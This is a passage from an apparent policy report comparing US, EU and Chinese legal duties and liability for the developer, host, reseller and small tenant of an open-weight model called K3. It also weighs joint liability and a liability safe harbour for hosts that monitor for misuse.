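US federal law requires certain online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children once they actually know about it. The duty covers companies that offer the public "computer storage or processing services", a phrase that fits Fireworks better than the European definition of hosting does. The coding firm could also be covered if customers can store files or exchange messages in its product. Since 2024, a company with fewer than 100 million monthly users has faced a fine of up to $600,000 the first time it knowingly and wilfully fails to report.

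The same law doesn't require anyone to search for the material. A host has to report it only after learning of it, which will rarely happen unless the host scans images.

The Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including realistic AI-generated ones. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Each violation may cost $53,088, according to Digital Watch's *FTC guidance sets out platform duties under Take It Down Act*. The removal requirement mainly covers services where users post material for others, so it probably doesn't apply to Fireworks's K3 endpoint or the coding assistant. It could cover a photo editor with a public gallery, however small the company.

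ComplexDiscovery's *Three Jurisdictions, Two Weeks* contrasts this American rule, which applies after somebody posts an image, with the EU's ban, which applies to the system that made it. A US tenant could therefore remove every reported image on time and still have no duty under this federal Act to stop its software from making more.

### Lawsuits and Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally prevents people from suing an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It doesn't protect a company that helped create or develop the information. If the clinic sued over the ransomware, its lawyers could argue that Fireworks helped create the code by running K3. Fireworks could reply that it only supplied a general tool and that the user asked for the code. The coding firm would have a slightly harder time defending itself because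 it added its own instructions to the prompt.

Congress wrote the law long before generative AI, and whether it applies to a model's answers is still uncertain. Without this protection, the clinic would still have to prove that each company had broken a legal duty. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack merely by offering their ordinary services to everyone and failing to remove supporters of the group behind it. A host could make a similar argument, but it would be less convincing if the host had ignored a specific warning about the attacker.

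### California and identity checks for cloud customers

California's law on frontier developers, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. These companies must publish information about their models and report critical safety incidents to the state. The largest must also publish a safety plan. K3 would have needed about 160 trillion tokens of training text to cross the threshold, which is ten times the EU's. Moonshot is probably exempt, and the law places no duties on a company that only runs or rents the model.

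The state's companion chatbot law instead places duties on the operator that makes the chatbot available to users, which would be the tenant. A ten-person company that used K3 for a companion app would need a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and would have to remind children that they are talking to software. Users harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Fireworks and Moonshot would have none of these duties if they only supplied the model.

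A third California law, passed in 2025, is more relevant to hosts. It presumes that a company has broken the rules if the company supplies a service that keeps a deepfake pornography site running and doesn't stop supplying it within 30 days of receiving evidence of what the site does. This presumption gives the company a reason to read complaints without requiring it to inspect every customer's traffic.

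These state laws may change. A December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal them by itself.

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American companies that rent out computing infrastructure to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report when those customers trained certain large models. The definition covered services on which customers can run software they choose. It would suit a marketplace for bare machines such as Vast.ai much better than it would a K3 endpoint, where Fireworks chooses the software. The proposal also left out American customers, so a domestic fraud ring could open an account without an identity check.

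### China

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, put more of the work on the company that serves the public. They define a provider to include a company that offers generative AI through a programming interface. A provider that finds illegal content must stop producing it, remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities. If it finds a user breaking the law, it must warn, restrict or cut off that user, keep records and report the case. Companies elsewhere mostly leave similar incident response to their contracts.

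The measures apply to services for the public in mainland China, so they wouldn't normally cover the K3 example if the firm's customers are elsewhere. If the firm opened its assistant to the Chinese public, it would probably be a provider itself. A Chinese host that served K3 through an interface could also be a provider, and the measures don't divide the duties between the two. The measures exempt companies that only develop or use the technology without offering it to the public, which could cover a host whose customers are all businesses.

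Services that can influence public opinion also need a security assessment and a filing with regulators before launch. An app that calls a model that has already completed this process can often use a simpler local registration, so a small tenant benefits from choosing such a model.

China also has an AI Safety Governance Framework, which reached version 3.0 in September 2026. It is guidance, while the interim measures are binding. Tse and colleagues report that TC260, the national standards committee behind the framework, has recommended that open-source developers and the communities that share their models agree on risk disclosure, forbidden uses and security duties. K3's licence forbids very few uses, so Moonshot could do more on that point.

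### What this means for a small tenant

The table applies the rules to the companies in the K3 example, assuming that the firm sells its coding assistant in each place.

| | Developer (Moonshot) | Host (Fireworks) | Reseller (Microsoft) | Tenant (the coding firm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Documentation, copyright policy and data summary; probably systemic-risk duties | Unclear; hosting duties for stored material | Unclear for access to a model alone | Must tell users they are dealing with AI; more duties for high-risk uses |
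| United States | Probably below California's threshold | Must report child sexual abuse material it knows about | The same, for its own services | Few duties for a coding tool; more if users store or post material |
| China | Provider duties for its own public service | Possibly a provider if it serves the public through an interface | The same | Probably a provider; may need to register |

A small firm with a coding tool has the fewest specific duties in the US, but it can't easily predict the outcome of a lawsuit. In the EU it has a short list of duties and somewhat more certainty. Its duties would be heaviest in China, because it would have to act against individual users and report them.

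The EU also lowers fines for small companies. The maximum for breaking the nudification ban is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized ones (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A photo-editing start-up with a turnover of €2 million would therefore risk at most €140,000. A host too large to qualify for the lower cap, with a turnover of €100 million, would risk up to €35 million, or 35 per cent of its turnover. The rule protects small tenants, but it could make a host of that size reluctant to serve image models.

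### Liability shared by all the companies

Victims usually can't tell which company in the chain failed. If the law made all the companies liable together, the clinic could recover its whole loss from any of them and leave them to divide the cost. Suppose the clinic lost $500,000 and a court put half the blame on the coding firm, 30 per cent on Fireworks and 20 per cent on Moonshot. If each company owed only its own share and the coding firm had only $50,000, the clinic would get $300,000. With joint liability, it could collect the full $500,000 from Fireworks.

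This would also give every company a reason to check the others. Fireworks would want to know whether its tenants kept logs, and Moonshot would want to know whether its hosts used filters. Contracts alone can't achieve this because victims don't sign them, and they may also be unfair between the companies. A roundtable convened by AI Singapore pointed out that tenants with few suppliers often have to accept whatever terms they are offered, and that some laws limit how much risk a company can pass on by contract (Norhashim, in *AI Governance Roundtable #1*).

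Joint liability can also make hosts pay more than their share. In the example, Fireworks would pay $500,000 and recover at most $50,000 from the firm. If it also collected Moonshot's $100,000, which might require a lawsuit in China, it would still be out $350,000, although its own share was $150,000. It could respond by raising prices or requiring tenants to carry insurance, and some small firms would lose access.

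Participants in the roundtable thought insurance works best when insurers have good information about a risk. They also worried that insurance could make companies less careful. Hosts publish so little about misuse that an insurer would struggle to set a fair price.

The roundtable also discussed how much an open developer should owe. A supplier of a general raw material would usually owe less than one that designs a specific component, especially if buyers can inspect the material. K3 has features of both, since anyone can examine its weights but not its training data.

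The EU is about to apply a limited form of joint liability. Its 2024 Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and lets an injured person claim the full amount from any liable company. Only people can claim under it, so a patient hurt by the ransomware attack might have a claim, but the clinic couldn't claim for its lost income. The patient would also have to show that the assistant was defective, and a tool that followed a criminal's instructions isn't obviously defective.

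### Protection in return for monitoring

Looking for misuse can increase a host's legal risk, because what the host finds may count as knowledge. Most flags from a large host's filter are likely to be false alarms. If every flag counted as knowledge, the host could be treated as knowing about tens of thousands of crimes a day that never happened, along with the real ones. It might decide it was safer not to run the filter.

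Some existing laws reduce this problem. The Digital Services Act lets a hosting service keep its protection from liability when it investigates illegal content voluntarily and in good faith. In the US, Section 230 protects services that block objectionable material in good faith, and another law limits the liability of companies that report child sexual abuse material. None of these protections was written for model hosts, and the first two may not cover a model's answers.

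A new law could protect hosts from lawsuits over misuse they missed if they had monitored to a set standard. This would suit Fireworks, which could then monitor more closely with less risk of being sued. Small tenants could also benefit if their host's monitoring counted towards their own duties.

The objection is that a host might buy the cheapest filter that met the standard and do nothing more to prevent misuse. Victims of attacks the filter missed would have no claim against the host, and a malicious tenant has no assets worth suing for. The standard could also push hosts to store prompts just to prove they had checked them.

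If hosts needed only a filter to qualify for the protection, the requirement would be easy to satisfy. Compliance would be harder to fake if they also had to run regular tests on real traffic, publish figures on alerts and suspensions, and reply to outside reports within a day. Hosts could meet all of these conditions by keeping classifier scores and test results, without storing every prompt. The protection should end when a host receives specific evidence of an attack and does nothing, because it can no longer claim it didn't know.
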